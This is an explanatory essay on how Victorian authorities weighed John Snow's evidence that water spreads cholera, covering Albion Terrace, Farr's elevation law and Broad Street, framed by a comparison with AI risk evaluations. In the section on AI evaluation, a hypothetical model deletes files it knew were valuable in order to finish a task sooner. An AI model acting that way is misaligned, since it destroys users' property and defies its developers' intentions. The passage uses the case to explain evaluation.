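# How John Snow's cholera evidence was set aside, and how AI developers weigh evidence of risk

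## What doctors believed about cholera in 1849 and what AI developers test for

In 1849, the London physician John Snow argued that cholera spreads when people swallow matter from the bowels of earlier patients, mainly in drinking water. He was right, but most British medical authorities went on blaming bad air, and many still did after the epidemic of 1866, eight years after his death. His case raises the question of why, and for how long, a profession rejects a correct finding in favor of the prevailing view, meaning what it already believes about the thing it is testing. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a version of this question when they test their models for signs of danger, because the results sometimes contradict what they already believe about a model.

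Cholera is an infection of the gut by the bacterium *Vibrio cholerae*. It causes a pale, watery diarrhoea, which doctors of the time compared to rice water, and the loss of fluid can kill within a day. Gilbert, in *On Cholera in Nineteenth-Century England*, counts four British epidemics. Snow's work falls in the middle of them:

- **1831–32.** Cholera enters Britain through the port of Sunderland and spreads across the country.
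- **1848–49.** The second epidemic kills 53,293 people in England in 1849 alone, according to the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*. Snow publishes his first pamphlet on the disease.
- **1853–54.** During the third epidemic Snow gathers evidence around a street pump in Soho and among the customers of two water companies in South London.
- **1858.** Snow dies. Official circles have still not accepted his explanation, as Halliday (2001), in *Death and miasma in Victorian London*, notes.
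- **1866.** The fourth and last epidemic strikes hardest in the East End of London.

The General Register Office, a government department, recorded every death in England with its cause. It published London's figures weekly, so from the second epidemic onward both sides could use them in their arguments.

Doctors reviewed and debated Snow's cholera theory in 1849, although popular accounts often say it was "ignored until 1866". *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* (Greenhalgh, 2021) gives a fuller account but still says that mainstream science finally rejected the bad-air theory after the 1866 outbreak. The record doesn't support that date either. Snow dated his pamphlet 29 August 1849, and the London Medical Gazette's *Review of Snow, On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* was in print by 14 September. The reviewer examined Snow's two main outbreaks, granted that one of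 them raised a probability, found no proof in either, and thanked him for trying. In October the Westminster Medical Society, a London doctors' society, spent two meetings on a fuller paper, Snow's *On the pathology and mode of communication of cholera*. *Water Supply in Relation to Health and Disease*, a later review of his enlarged 1855 edition, credited him with bringing the subject unprecedented attention. *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies* (Eyler, 2001) concludes that his colleagues objected less to his theory than to his dismissing every other explanation.

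Clark's *Lectures on Cholera*, published in May 1866, still presented Snow's view to students in New York as one theory among several. Luckin (1977), in *The Final Catastrophe*, found that even among the most advanced British epidemiologists, only a minority fully accepted that water had been decisive in spreading that summer's epidemic.

### Air, contagion and ferments

Snow's contemporaries disagreed about a good deal, but most of them looked for the cause of cholera in the air.

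According to miasma theory, epidemic disease came from air tainted by decaying matter such as sewage, corpses or rotting vegetables. Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues explain in *A Rivalry of Foulness* that, under this theory, the same vapours could cause cholera, typhoid, typhus or ordinary diarrhoea in the right conditions. Believers in the theory therefore saw a sick person as evidence of an unhealthy place, and not as a particular danger to the neighbours.

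Contagion meant transmission from person to person, but in a narrower sense than today's. Doctors modelled it on diseases such as measles, in which they believed that people nearby inhaled an emanation from the patient and it passed through the lungs into the blood. Snow, who had treated cholera as an apprentice in 1832, had thought of the disease this way himself for well over a decade. In his 1849 pamphlet, *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera*, he complained that opponents of contagion argued as if inhalation were the only possible route. Many doctors agreed with him that cholera travels with people. Snow said that "a great portion of the medical profession" held this view, and the Gazette's reviewer called it the generally received doctrine. His new claims were that people caught cholera by swallowing its cause and, above all, that water could spread it.

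Some positions fell in between. *Periscope*, a medical article that attacked the official health board, argued that a patient could pass on typhus or cholera only amid filth and foul air, and that cleaning and ventilating the room prevented this.

Plain miasma theory didn't explain why cholera came in 1849 but not in 1840, when, as the Gazette's reviewer pointed out, the affected districts had the same heat, damp and filth. Zymotic theory, a chemical version of miasma theory, addressed this by adding a disease ferment that acts on organic filth in air, water or the body, much as leaven works on dough. William Farr, who ran the statistics at the General Register Office, coined the term from the Greek for ferment and took much of the chemistry from the German chemist Justus Liebig. In Farr's version, as Eyler describes it, each epidemic disease had its own non-living ferment, and he called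 the one for cholera "cholerine". Most ferments entered through the lungs, and in extreme filth one might form out of ordinary organic matter with no earlier patient.

That last possibility divided Farr from Snow, who held that every case of cholera came from a previous one. Snow thought people caught it only by swallowing matter from earlier cases, mainly in water, and critics came to call this the exclusive water theory. Zymotic theory also had a place for water, since foul water was more organic filth for the ferment to work on. As Paneth and colleagues point out, a doctor could therefore accept evidence against a water supply and still hold zymotic theory.

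### Why bad air was a reasonable belief

Parliament had set up the General Board of Health in 1848, with limited powers to approve local spending on sanitation and to issue rules during epidemics. Its medical inspector for London was the anatomist Richard Grainger. In *Sanitary report on epidemic cholera as it prevailed in London*, Grainger counted 14,601 cholera deaths in the capital over 62 weeks, one for every 151 inhabitants. The labouring classes suffered most, tradesmen and their families came next, and the gentry largely escaped. Typhus had already doubled in London between 1844 and 1848, and Grainger held that whatever favoured fever in a district also favoured cholera. The weather fitted this view too, since the air was hot and stagnant in the worst weeks, from mid-August to mid-September 1849, and moved at about half its usual rate over August and September.

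To investigate whether cholera was contagious, the Board asked Edmund Parkes, a doctor who had seen a lot of cholera in India, to trace the first cases in London. He found 28 cases between 22 September and 10 October 1848, in ten localities far apart. He could not show that the first patient in any locality had been near a patient from another. The Board concluded that the disease had not spread by contact or proximity. Parkes's findings are good evidence against a poison that people must inhale at close range. They are much weaker evidence against a poison that travels by water, but few people in 1848 had such a poison in mind.

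Parkes also had what looked like direct experiments. He later recalled, in a passage that Eyler quotes, that men had tasted and drunk cholera evacuations in 1832, and had given them to animals, without effect. Doctors got the fluids into cuts during dissections and stayed well. Washerwomen who handled the linen of the sick did not suffer more than other people. Stomach acid kills many cholera bacteria, so a person can swallow some and escape, but nobody could have known that at the time.

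Foul air and foul water usually went together, which weakened the case for air. A court with an overflowing cesspool was likely to have a tainted well, so a map of the deaths would look much the same under either theory. To tell the theories apart, Snow looked for people who breathed the same air but drank different water.

Miasma theory also had practical results. Edwin Chadwick, who was the leading sanitary reformer but not a doctor, published a report in 1842 on the living conditions of the labouring population, arguing for house drains to carry noxious smells out of dwellings. He became one of the first members of the General Board of Health. Gilbert credits him with starting a serious sanitary movement despite official inertia and ratepayers who resented the cost. The movement may even have done a lot to improve the water. Paneth and colleagues cite Arthur Newsholme, a public health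 official who had known Chadwick, who thought so in 1927 but also believed that the reformers' hostility to the idea of contagion had slowed progress.

The reformers' drains removed the smell from people's houses, but in the short run they made things worse by carrying sewage into many Londoners' drinking water. Private companies supplied London's water, and the two that competed for customers in parts of South London took theirs from the Thames in the middle of the city and did not filter it. The Victorian Web's *John Snow, M.D* puts the number of sewage outlets on the river at around sixty. As householders gave up their cesspools, more of the city's waste went into the river, and Snow remarked in his autumn paper that the Thames had grown dirtier as a result.

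### What an AI developer tests for

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, usually before release. The evaluators write a set of tasks and give them to the model, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line on an isolated computer. They record what the model writes and does, and a person, a program or a second model scores the record. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model can find a flaw in a piece of software and use it to break in. Others measure conduct, such as whether the model cheats when a task is too hard to finish honestly.

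The developer's own staff run many of these tests. Developers also hire outside contractors and give early access to government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Based on the results, a developer decides whether to release the model, to which customers, and with what safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests. The developer may also train the model further or keep it for internal use.

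A bad test result may be caused by the model or by its surroundings. Only the first is misalignment, which means that a model acts against its developers' intentions for reasons within the model. Suppose a model deletes a customer's files during a test. If the instructions wrongly listed those files as rubbish, the evaluators should repair the test. But if the model had read that the files were valuable and deleted them anyway to finish sooner, the fault is in the model, and rewriting the test will not fix it. To find the cause, evaluators often read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because a model can act on considerations that it never writes down. Two competent people can therefore read the same record and disagree about the cause, as doctors did about a cluster of deaths beside a cesspool and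 a well.

Unlike the medical authorities of 1849, who did not sell water, an AI developer judges evidence about a product it sells, and an unwelcome verdict may prevent a release. The medical authorities still had a stake in having been right, as AI developers do. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* points out that the sanitary reformers had led the effort to build sewers that emptied into the Thames, so a water theory of cholera implied that their own remedy was part of the problem.

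### Accommodation and durable dismissal

People can accommodate an unwelcome finding, which means accepting it but fitting it into the theory it seems to contradict. For example, the managers of an imaginary hospital might believe that wounds become infected because patients are in poor health. A nurse counts the cases and finds infection three times as common after operations in the east theatre as in the west. The managers check her figures, accept them, and conclude that the east theatre is dangerous for patients who are already weak. They have some reason to keep their theory, because surgeons may have been sending their frailest patients to the east theatre, and the nurse's count cannot rule that out. Their response also does some good, since they now send frail patients to the west.

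The next year the hospital assigns patients to the two theatres at random. Strong patients catch infections as often as weak ones in the east theatre, while hardly anyone catches one in the west theatre. If the managers now close the east theatre and search it for a fault, they have corrected themselves within a year. If they keep to the old explanation, this is a durable dismissal, which means that a finding stays set aside after better evidence for it has appeared. Overruling the nurse for ten years would not have been a durable dismissal if nobody had added anything to her first count.

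## Snow's first argument and Farr's law of elevation, 1849 to 1853

Snow knew that his evidence in 1849 was suggestive but open to other explanations. He had held his theory since late 1848 and had told a few colleagues about it that winter, but he thought the evidence was too scattered to persuade many people. In August 1849 he heard of two outbreaks that looked like more direct proof, and he wrote his pamphlet within days. He presented his opinions "not as matters of certainty" but as more probable than any others on offer.

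### From the gut to the water supply

Snow started from the order in which the symptoms appear. When a poison gets into the blood, as doctors supposed it did in measles, the patient shivers, aches and has a quick pulse before the disease shows in any particular part of the body. In cholera the bowels are affected first, and some patients felt so slightly ill at that stage that they could not believe they had it. The later symptoms followed from the loss of fluid. The physician Alfred Garrod had found that the blood of cholera patients contained unusually little water. Snow argued that such thick blood could hardly pass through the smallest vessels, which would explain the collapse, the laboured breathing and the failing kidneys without a poison in the blood.

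Snow added an argument from treatment in his fuller paper of that autumn, reprinted in the annotated edition *John Snow elevates his ideas to the theoretical level*. He argued that chalk, opium and catechu (an astringent made from acacia trees) could usually stop the disease while it was still only diarrhoea, and that it was hard to see how chalk could neutralise a poison in the blood.

The rest of the theory followed in steps:

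1. The poison acts directly on the lining of the gut, so the patient must have swallowed it.
2. An epidemic grows from a few cases to many, so the poison must multiply, and it does so in the gut.
3. It therefore leaves the body in the patient's discharges.
4. Other people swallow traces of the discharges, either from unwashed hands and the food they have touched, or in water that drains and sewers have fouled.

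Snow compared this with intestinal worms, whose eggs people swallow without knowing it, though he did not claim that a living creature caused cholera. The discharges had almost no colour or smell, so a nurse could easily carry them on her hands to the family's dinner. This explained why doctors who visited the sick usually escaped, while the women who laid out the dead, and ate and drank as they did so, often caught the disease. It also explained why miners suffered more than any other group, since they spent about eight hours at a time in pits without privies and ate there with dirty hands.

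Snow argued in his autumn paper that if cholera had spread only by people's hands, it would have stayed mostly in poor and crowded homes, whereas water could carry it to people of every class who had never been near a patient. Even in a district with a bad water supply, he thought water caused only the scattered first cases, and that these people then infected those around them.

Snow also gave correct answers to two obvious objections, though he could not prove either answer. To explain why so many people escaped cholera, he suggested that the stomach could destroy the poison. This would also explain why attacks often followed a bout of drunkenness, when digestion was weak. To critics who said that the Thames would dilute the poison to nothing, he replied that it probably consisted of tiny particles, which cannot be divided forever without losing their properties.

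The argument was weakest at its first step. Symptoms that begin in the gut don't prove that the patient swallowed a poison, because an inhaled poison can travel in the blood and damage a single distant organ. No one had shown that the discharges were poisonous, either. The Bristol physician William Budd, who reasoned much as Snow did, announced a month later that a fungus was the cause, but microscopists soon rejected his claim. Eyler thinks Budd's failure convinced Snow that only evidence from outbreaks would win people over.

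### Albion Terrace

One of the two outbreaks in the pamphlet struck Surrey Buildings, a court of fourteen small houses in Horsleydown, near the Thames. The court backed onto another, and the two shared a drain and an open sewer, but in Surrey Buildings dirty water from a gutter leaked into the well. Eleven people died there and only one in the other court. Snow admitted he couldn't explain why all the victims were women and children. Nearly all the survivors had moved away, so he couldn't ask why the men had escaped.

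The larger outbreak was at Albion Terrace, a row of seventeen comfortable houses on the Wandsworth Road, south of the river. One spring supplied all the houses. Its water ran through a brick channel between Nos. 7 and 8, then along the backs of the houses, filling a tank behind each. Pipes joined the tanks, so anything that got into one could reach the others. Each house also had a cesspool four feet from its tank. When a surveyor opened the ground, he found full cesspools, a drain with almost no bottom and a water pipe with leaking joints.

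On 26 July 1849 a storm burst a drain near No. 8 and flooded two of the houses with stinking water. Afterwards, most residents found their drinking water more or less foul. A woman at No. 13 died of cholera on 28 July. Another resident fell ill on 30 July, more followed in the first days of August, and then the disease spread along the row. Snow counted twenty deaths in ten of the houses, and four or five more among people who had fled. All seven people at No. 6 caught cholera, and six died. The houses opposite, behind and at each end of the row had no cases at the time.

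Snow examined the water himself and found six to nine inches of dark, foul sediment in the tank behind No. 7. The sediment contained currant husks and grape stones that had passed through somebody's bowels.

The General Board of Health's inspector, Dr Milroy, instead blamed an open sewer 400 feet to the north, bad smells from the kitchen sinks and a heap of rubbish in the cellar of No. 13. The local registrar also described the rubbish in notes that the General Register Office published. He reported two years of refuse and two feet of wet soil covered with maggots, and mentioned that the drains had burst into the water tank. Farr's office grouped the cellar, the tank and the sewer together as fuel for the epidemic, like "turpentine to flames".

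Snow had good replies to Milroy. The nineteen houses between the sewer and the terrace had no cholera. The same storm had raised bad smells in thousands of London houses. In the terrace itself, the smell was worst in the two flooded houses, where people had only diarrhoea or mild attacks. A rubbish heap at No. 13 could hardly have poisoned houses at the other end of the row.

The outbreak gave strong grounds for thinking that whatever killed these people had spread through the water pipes. It could not show how the first patient caught the disease, as Snow acknowledged. She had been unwell for three or four days when she died, so her illness began before or around the time of the storm. The outbreak also could not show that the poison came from cholera patients, since sewage of any kind might have done the harm. Some nurses who arrived after the residents had stopped using the water fell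 ill too. Snow attributed this to soiled hands or to food already in the house, which was reasonable, but allowing a second route made his theory harder to disprove. Only one household on the same supply is recorded as having refused the water, that of a gentleman in the next street who had always distrusted it and who stayed well.

### Farr's law

Farr's report on the epidemic, published in 1852, had a hundred-page introduction followed by about 300 pages of tables, charts and maps. He examined a wide range of factors that might affect cholera, including age, sex, rainfall, wind, crowding and wealth. He also found that more people died on Tuesdays than on any other day of the week, and suggested that drinking on Mondays was a cause.

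One factor stood out. Cholera killed most people on low ground. Across England, as the General Register Office reported, coastal districts suffered three times as much as inland ones, and deaths usually fell as one moved up a river from its port. In London, Farr had the average height of 38 districts above the high-water mark of the Thames, and he found that he could describe the deaths with a formula:

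C = C′(e′ + a)/(e + a)

Here C and C′ are the cholera deaths per 10,000 inhabitants in two districts, e and e′ are the heights of those districts in feet, and a is a constant, 12.8. Anyone who knows the deaths in one district can calculate the deaths expected in another using only the two heights. Under the formula, if about 13 feet is added to each district's height, deaths multiplied by height are the same everywhere. Farr added the 13 feet because Londoners live and sleep in houses, at about that distance above the ground.

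*Reports on Epidemic Cholera*, by the London physicians Baly and Gull, includes a table of districts' heights and deaths taken from the official returns. Islington, for example, stood 88 feet above high water and lost 22 people in every 10,000. Holborn stood at 53 feet, so the formula gives it 22 × (88 + 12.8)/(53 + 12.8), or about 34 deaths per 10,000. The actual figure was 35.

Farr did the same for eight heights, mostly using averages over several districts. Eyler gives both series, in deaths per 10,000:

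| Height in feet | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 174 | 99 | 53 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 20 | 6 |
| Observed | 177 | 102 | 65 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The formula gives about 36 at 50 feet, so the exact match there looks like a mistake, but the fit is still remarkably close. The only large discrepancy is at 30 feet. Farr traced it to the districts of Wandsworth, West London and Bethnal Green.

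Farr then checked the law against smaller areas and thought they confirmed it. In the parish of Lambeth, deaths per 10,000 fell from 163 near the river to 90 at Kennington, 55 at Brixton and 5 on the hill at Norwood. William Duncan, the medical officer of health for Liverpool, grouped the city's districts by height and, as Eyler notes, reported that the law held there too.

### Why height seemed to mean bad air

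Miasma theory had led people to expect a pattern like this. Sewage and other filth run downhill and collect on the flat ground beside a river, where drains work badly. The vapour from it, which Farr compared to smoke, should be thickest at the bottom of the valley and thin out as it rises. Farr also considered air pressure and temperature, but they hardly change over ten feet, while the deaths changed a great deal. The law also fitted what doctors already believed about a whole family of diseases, and Farr pointed out that plague, yellow fever and malarial fevers were worst on low ground.

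Farr's explanation was also attractive because it was a law that could predict deaths from elevation, whereas Snow had only a chain of reasoning and a collection of outbreaks. Eyler writes that Farr was convinced that a regularity with so much predictive power must reveal something fundamental about the disease. Snow later called the law a "remarkable coincidence", but Farr never accepted this.

Farr knew how many people had died at each height, but nobody had measured the poison in the air there. He inferred that it thinned out with height as the deaths did. At his request, the meteorologist James Glaisher estimated that about four million gallons of water evaporated from the Thames in London each day. On summer nights the river was warmer than the air, and Farr pictured it "breathing incessantly into the vast sleeping city tainted vapours". He admitted that the amount of organic matter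 in the vapour was still to be determined.

The theory could also accommodate exceptions. Merthyr Tydfil, a Welsh mining town, stood on higher ground than Cardiff but had a higher death rate. The General Register Office attributed this to the town's filthy streets, and mentioned in passing that its wells probably took in house refuse. Snow's autumn paper used the town as an example of people drinking from wells that sewage had reached.

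### Height and water went together

Foul air and foul water occurred in the same places across London, as they did in a single court. The low districts of South London had the dirtiest company water and also had worse wells. A water company's engineer had testified that wells and cesspools south of the river were often about the same depth, eight to twelve feet, while wells north of the river had to be at least thirty feet deep.

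Farr's report contained the figures for comparing districts by their water. The deaths in this table are his, and the heights are those that Baly and Gull gave for the same groups:

| Source of water | Districts | Deaths per 10,000 | Height in feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames at Kew and Hammersmith, above most of the sewage | 6 | 15 | 12 to 100 |
| New River, Lea and Ravensbourne | 20 | 48 | 2 to 88 |
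| Thames from Battersea to Waterloo Bridge | 12 | 123 | −2 to 22 |

People with the dirtiest river water died at eight times the rate of people with the cleanest. They also lived on the lowest ground, so the table can't show whether the water or the elevation mattered.

But at least one pair of districts had the same elevation but different water supplies. Westminster and St Olave, in Southwark, both stood two feet above high water. Starting from Islington, Farr's formula predicts about 150 deaths per 10,000 in each, but St Olave had 181 and Westminster had 68. The Southwark Company supplied St Olave with unfiltered Thames water. The Chelsea Company, which supplied Westminster and served the royal court and much of the aristocracy, also took water from the Thames but used large settling reservoirs and expensive filters.

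Snow's autumn paper contained this comparison, with early figures, three years before Farr's report. The weekly returns had already drawn attention to height, and Snow answered that the relation depended "altogether on the water used by the people". He thought poverty could not explain the difference, because much of Westminster was crowded with destitute people. He also cited Brixton as the opposite case, since it was hilly and fairly prosperous but got most of its water from the middle of London. He put its death rate at about twice that of the districts north of the river, using an old population figure that he admitted was probably too low. Farr's later rate of 55 is more reliable and still well above the roughly 33 that the formula gives for Brixton's height.

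Farr had noticed too that Westminster had the lowest death rate of the nine lowest-lying districts and was the only one of them with the Chelsea Company's water. He treated this as a disturbance of the main law and didn't follow it up, though he could have compared Westminster with St Olave by simple subtraction. In *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004) reanalysed his data for the 38 districts using logistic regression, a statistical method Farr didn't have, which can weigh several possible causes at once. They concluded that the figures show the importance of the water supply.

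### What Farr made of Snow's theory

Farr knew Snow's theory. He reviewed many theories in his report, including some that blamed volcanoes or electricity in the air, and called Snow's "in many respects the most important theory that has yet been propounded". He quoted Snow at length and summarised him accurately. In Snow's account, patients from Hamburg had brought the cholera matter to London, it had multiplied in people's intestines, and the water supply could then deliver it to nearly every house. Farr found this almost too disgusting to write about, but conceded that Snow had shown it to be possible "to a very considerable extent".

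Farr thought that dangerous matter in the water would reach people only in some places or in rare circumstances. Some companies filtered their water, others took it from higher up the river, and chemists told him that sewage in a river was constantly breaking down into harmless substances. Even so, the General Register Office printed Snow's precautions about water, hand-washing and soiled linen, and Farr told readers that nobody could prudently neglect them.

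Farr left open whether the cholera poison could form without an earlier patient, the point that divided him from Snow, and whether it travelled by water, by contact or by every route at once. He wrote that observations exact enough to decide "have yet to be made". In the meantime he accounted for the evidence about water chiefly by treating a filthy river as another source of bad air.

### The College of Physicians' verdict

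The Royal College of Physicians examined Snow's theory more severely. In the autumn of 1849 its Cholera Committee sent questions to doctors across the country, including whether drinking water could have brought the infection, and received more than four hundred replies. William Baly, who wrote the report on how cholera spreads, then waited for Farr's figures and worked through the death returns without a clerk. The volume containing his report appeared in 1854, and The Spectator reviewed it on 25 March.

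Baly took Snow seriously. He granted that some drinking water contained matter from human bowels, and he thought several of the outbreaks remarkable. He agreed that the residents of Albion Terrace did not visit one another often, so either the water or the air must have spread the disease there. But he thought bad plumbing was so common among the poor that an outbreak beside a leaking cesspool might easily be a coincidence.

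Baly's best objections came from places where cholera deaths did not follow the water supply. Snow had emphasized Hull, where deaths rose from 300 in the first epidemic to 1,178 in the second after the town switched from spring water to sewage-tainted river water. Baly answered that deaths had also risen in Wigan, from 30 to 563, and in Portsmouth, from 86 to 568, without any such change. In Hull, an asylum with spring water and an infirmary with river water each had nine cases and four deaths. Cholera killed 363 people in Sunderland, which pumped its water from nearly forty fathoms underground.

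Another objection came from Baly and Gull's table of London districts, in which deaths still tended to fall with elevation among customers of the same water company. Wandsworth had 100 deaths per 10,000 and St Olave 181, although the Southwark Company served both. Baly also asked how the discharges of two patients in Horsleydown could have infected 26 people, from Woolwich to Chelsea, within about a week. If nursing the sick and drinking plain water were the main dangers, he argued, women and children should have suffered much more than men, but they had not.

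Some of this evidence against Snow was weaker than it looked. When local doctors told Baly that their water was pure, they mostly meant that it looked clean or came from a good spring. Snow had kept a bottle of water from one of the Albion Terrace tanks until the filth in it rotted away, and after that, taste, smell and chemical tests could not distinguish it from clean spring water. Snow also claimed that water started scattered outbreaks, which then spread from hand to mouth, and this allowed for differences in cholera between crowded and uncrowded districts supplied by the same company. In his chapter on Snow, Baly compared districts supplied by the same company, but he did not compare Westminster with St Olave, though his own table put both at the same height. Snow had more difficulty explaining the Hull institutions and the towns with deep wells, and he had no way of proving that those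 wells were foul.

Baly concluded that the theory, "as a whole, then, is untenable". He favoured the idea of a poison that grew in foul, damp air and was carried partly by people and partly by the wind. He allowed that foul water might also breed the poison, and he wanted the question investigated. He cited Farr's four million gallons of vapour as an example of how dirty water could harm a city. Rejecting the exclusive water theory was defensible on the evidence from 1849, even though it was wrong.

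### Farr writes to the water companies

Farr was looking for better evidence before the College's volume came out. Cholera had returned to England in 1853, and on 13 October, at his suggestion, the General Register Office asked London's water companies where they got their water, how they filtered or purified it, and whether they had changed their source since the last epidemic. According to *Historiographical Unpacking*, a commentary on Snow's and Farr's investigations, the office questioned ten companies, and eight had answered by mid-November.

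When Farr published the answers, he wrote that measuring the effect of water would require comparing two groups of people who lived at the same height, with equal space and means and the same occupations, one drinking water from Battersea and the other from Kew. He didn't expect to find such groups in London, where the poorest and lowest-lying districts generally had the worst water. But one of the two companies competing in South London, the Lambeth, had moved its intake upstream, beyond the reach of the tide, while the other still pumped from Battersea.

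## The evidence from Broad Street and South London, 1854 to 1856

Cholera returned to London in July 1854. In mid-August, Snow began visiting houses in South London where people had died of it, to find out which company supplied their water. Two weeks later, a far more violent outbreak began around Broad Street in Soho. Brody, Rip and colleagues recount in *Map-making and myth-making in Broad Street* that Snow suspended his South London inquiry for several days to investigate it. He described both inquiries in the enlarged edition of his book, published in January 1855. South London gave the stronger evidence, although Broad Street is much better known.

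### The Broad Street pump

The outbreak began on the night of 31 August. Snow counted more than five hundred fatal attacks in ten days within 250 yards of the corner where Cambridge Street joined Broad Street. In less than six days, over three-quarters of the people in the worst-affected streets had fled.

Snow already had a theory that cholera spread through water, so he looked at the water first. The piped water came from a clean part of the Thames, but he had lived in the area and knew that most residents preferred to drink from the pumps, especially the one in Broad Street. When he examined that pump's water on the evening of 3 September, he found so little impurity that he hesitated to draw a conclusion. Almost everybody thought the water was pure, and it was cleaner than the harmless water from some other pumps in the parish.

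Snow turned instead to a General Register Office list of deaths for the week ending 2 September, and inquired about the 83 people who had died in the last three days of that week. Seventy-three of them had lived in the area around the pump. He learned that 61 of these used to drink its water. In six cases nobody was left to ask, and in another six his informants said that the person had not drunk it. The other ten had lived nearer to a different pump. Five of their families always sent to Broad Street for water because they preferred it, and three of the dead were children who went to school near the pump. The remaining two deaths were about as many as Snow would have expected without an outbreak.

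So at least 68 of the 83 had probably drunk from the pump. That count is weak evidence by itself, because most people who lived near a popular pump drank from it, including many who stayed well. Snow didn't know how many survivors had drunk the water, so he couldn't calculate how much drinking it increased the danger. He also suggested that the six who had supposedly avoided the water might have drunk it unknowingly. Public houses mixed it with spirits, and small shops sold it with effervescing powder as sherbet. A coffee shop served it at dinner, and its keeper knew of nine customers who had already died. These explanations are plausible, but they don't show that any of the six drank the water.

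### The people who should have died and the people who should not

Snow's better evidence came from people whose drinking water did not match the air they breathed.

The brewery in Broad Street stood close to the pump and employed more than seventy men. None of them died, and only two felt even slightly ill. The proprietor, Mr Huggins, told Snow that the men had an allowance of malt liquor and that he believed they never drank water. The brewery also had its own deep well. A factory at 37 Broad Street that made percussion caps for guns kept two tubs of pump water for its workers, and eighteen of about two hundred died. At the same rate, the brewery would have lost six or seven men.

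The workhouse in Poland Street had houses with cholera deaths on three sides, but only five of its 535 inmates died of the disease. Snow reckoned that more than a hundred would have died at the rate of the surrounding streets. The workhouse had its own well and a piped supply, and its inmates never sent to Broad Street for water.

Other people drank the water but breathed little or none of the local air. A man from Brighton arrived at 6 Poland Street just after his brother had died of cholera. He stayed for about twenty minutes, ate some steak, drank a small glass of brandy and pump water, and left for Pentonville. He fell ill the next evening and died the day after.

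The most telling case was a widow of 59 who lived at West End, in Hampstead. Her son told Snow that she had not been near Broad Street for many months. But she liked the water there, and a cart that went to West End every day used to bring her a large bottle of it. She drank some on the evening of Thursday 31 August and more on Friday, fell ill that evening, and died on Saturday. A niece who was visiting her also drank it, went home to a high and healthy part of Islington, and died of cholera. Neither neighbourhood had any other cholera at the time. A servant also drank from the bottle and suffered little or nothing.

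With only two deaths, coincidence can't be ruled out as it could be with hundreds. But anyone who blamed the air of Soho had to suppose that two women miles away caught cholera by chance just after drinking water from the middle of the outbreak.

Some of Snow's rivals blamed the outbreak on recent sewer work. Others blamed an old burial pit for plague victims, although its supposed site lay just outside the worst area. Snow answered the first group by citing the sewer engineer Joseph Bazalgette, who had observed that the streets with new sewers suffered less than the rest.

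### The pump handle

In the popular version of the story, which McLeod (2000) retells, Snow used a map of the deaths to identify the pump, persuaded the parish to remove its handle, and saw the deaths drop immediately. The map came later. It includes deaths up to the end of September, and Snow had suspected the pump before he had even seen a list of the dead. He did meet the parish's Board of Guardians on the evening of 7 September, and they had the handle off the next day. But his own table of fatal attacks, arranged by the day each illness began, contradicts the end of the story:

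| Date | 31 Aug | 1 Sept | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal attacks | 56 | 143 | 116 | 54 | 46 | 36 | 20 | 28 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Snow had dates for 571 fatal attacks between 19 August and 30 September, and 499 of them occurred in the eight days before the pump handle was removed on 8 September. He pointed out that much of the decline was due to residents fleeing the area, and admitted that it was "impossible to decide" whether the well was still poisonous when the handle was removed or had already become harmless.

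Snow also couldn't show how the poison had got into the well. When workmen opened it, their superintendent told him the brickwork had no hole or crevice. A sewer ran within a few yards, and there were cesspools in the neighbourhood. The ornithologist John Gould, who lived near the pump and usually drank from it, had noticed on 2 September that fresh water from it smelled offensive. Snow concluded that evacuations from some earlier patient must have reached the well, but he was still inferring this when his book went to press.

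The parish then held its own inquiry and traced the contamination of the well to 40 Broad Street, beside the pump. Snow reported in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*, a paper of October 1856, that the contents of a cesspool had been soaking for months through the three feet of earth between it and the well. The probable first case was a baby in the house. Prabhu (2021), in *John Snow and the Pump Handle of Public Health*, names her as Frances Lewis, who died on 2 September after four days of violent diarrhoea, so her illness began just before the outbreak. According to Eyler, the inquiry suggested that the water in which her mother washed her nappies had carried the infection into the well.

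This finding supported Snow's theory more than the removal of the handle did. If ordinary sewage caused cholera, as believers in zymotic theory thought it could under the right conditions, the well should have made people ill all summer. Hundreds of people drank from it every day while the cesspool leaked and cholera spread in other parts of London, but the streets around it had only a few scattered cases. Then a baby in a house that used the cesspool fell ill, and within two or three days cholera had struck more than five hundred people. The diagnosis is the weak point, since nobody could prove that the baby had cholera rather than some other diarrhoea.

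### Two companies in the same streets

The South London inquiry took advantage of the Lambeth Company's move upstream to Thames Ditton in 1852. Its rival, the Southwark and Vauxhall Company, was still at Battersea. *Historiographical Unpacking* explains that an Act of Parliament required the other companies to leave the tidal river too, but gave them until August 1855. As a result, only one of the two companies had clean water during the epidemic of 1853–54.

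Farr had compared the districts in November 1853. He found 94 cholera deaths per 100,000 people where the Southwark and Vauxhall company was the main water supplier, and 61 where both it and the Lambeth company had customers. Snow repeated the comparison with sub-districts, the smaller areas in which registrars recorded deaths. The rate was 114 in the twelve sub-districts with only Southwark and Vauxhall water, and 60 in sixteen others where both companies had customers. Three places with only Lambeth water had no deaths, but fewer than 15,000 people lived there.

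These figures had the same weakness as those of 1849, because whole districts differ in elevation, crowding and wealth as well as in water supply. Snow found a way round this in evidence that Joseph Quick, a water engineer, had given to an earlier official commission. In much of South London, two water companies had once competed for customers house by house, so both still had pipes in the same streets, and neighbouring houses often had different suppliers. Each company served rich and poor, in large and small houses.

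This is now a standard example of a natural experiment, a situation, not arranged by the researcher, in which otherwise similar groups differ in one suspected cause. In his book, Snow called it a better test of the water than anyone could have designed. Some 300,000 people had fallen into two groups, in most cases without knowing it. Snow asserted that the groups were alike and did not measure it, but there was good reason to believe him. Owners and occupiers had chosen their water company years before, when both companies supplied dirty water, so they could not have been choosing between clean water and dirty water.

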